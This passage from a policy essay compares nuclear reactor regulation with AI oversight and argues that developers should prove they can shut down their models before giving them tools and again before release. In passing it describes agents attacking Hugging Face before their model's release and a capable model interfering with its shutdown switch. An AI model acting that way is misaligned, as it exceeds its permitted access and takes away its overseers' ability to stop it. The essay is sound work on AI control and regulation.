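Nuclear plant operators and AI developers both ask the public to rely on protective actions that are seldom needed. Both know more about their systems than any regulator does, and much of the harm from a failure could fall on people who never agreed to the risk. In both cases, engineers can test many of the protective steps before normal operation begins. These similarities support the principle that the operator should provide the evidence.

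The comparison with nuclear reactors is weaker when it comes to the time available. Analysts can calculate roughly how long a reactor core will survive without cooling, but nobody can calculate as reliably how long an AI agent can run uncontrolled before it does harm, because its next action might be to send a harmless message or steal a password. A regulator would have to base the limit on shutdown time on a judgement about how many uncontrolled actions are acceptable, and revise it as models get faster.

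American developers also don't need a licence to release a model, so a regulator has no licence to withhold. Congress or a state would have to create one, or ban the sale of models without proven shutdown times. A third option is to follow the EU's rules on algorithmic trading, under which the authorities license the investment firm and the firm must test its own algorithms. An AI regulator could approve a developer's testing process and inspect samples of its work, without approving every model. That would suit products that change every few weeks much better than a nuclear-style licence would.

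An AI model can also do harm before its release, whereas a new reactor poses little danger until it starts up. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI had released the model behind them, so proof required only at release would have come too late. The developer should demonstrate a shutdown before it gives a new model tools and a possible route to outside systems, even for an internal test. Release to customers would require a second demonstration that covers the larger number of copies and the services that depend on them.

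A developer can run much of the first demonstration before the new model exists, using an older model on the same computers with the same accounts and control software. When the new model is ready, a shorter test may be enough if the rest of the system hasn't changed. But if the new model is much better at attacking computers, the developer should repeat the full test, because the older model may have been unable to interfere with the shutdown switch.
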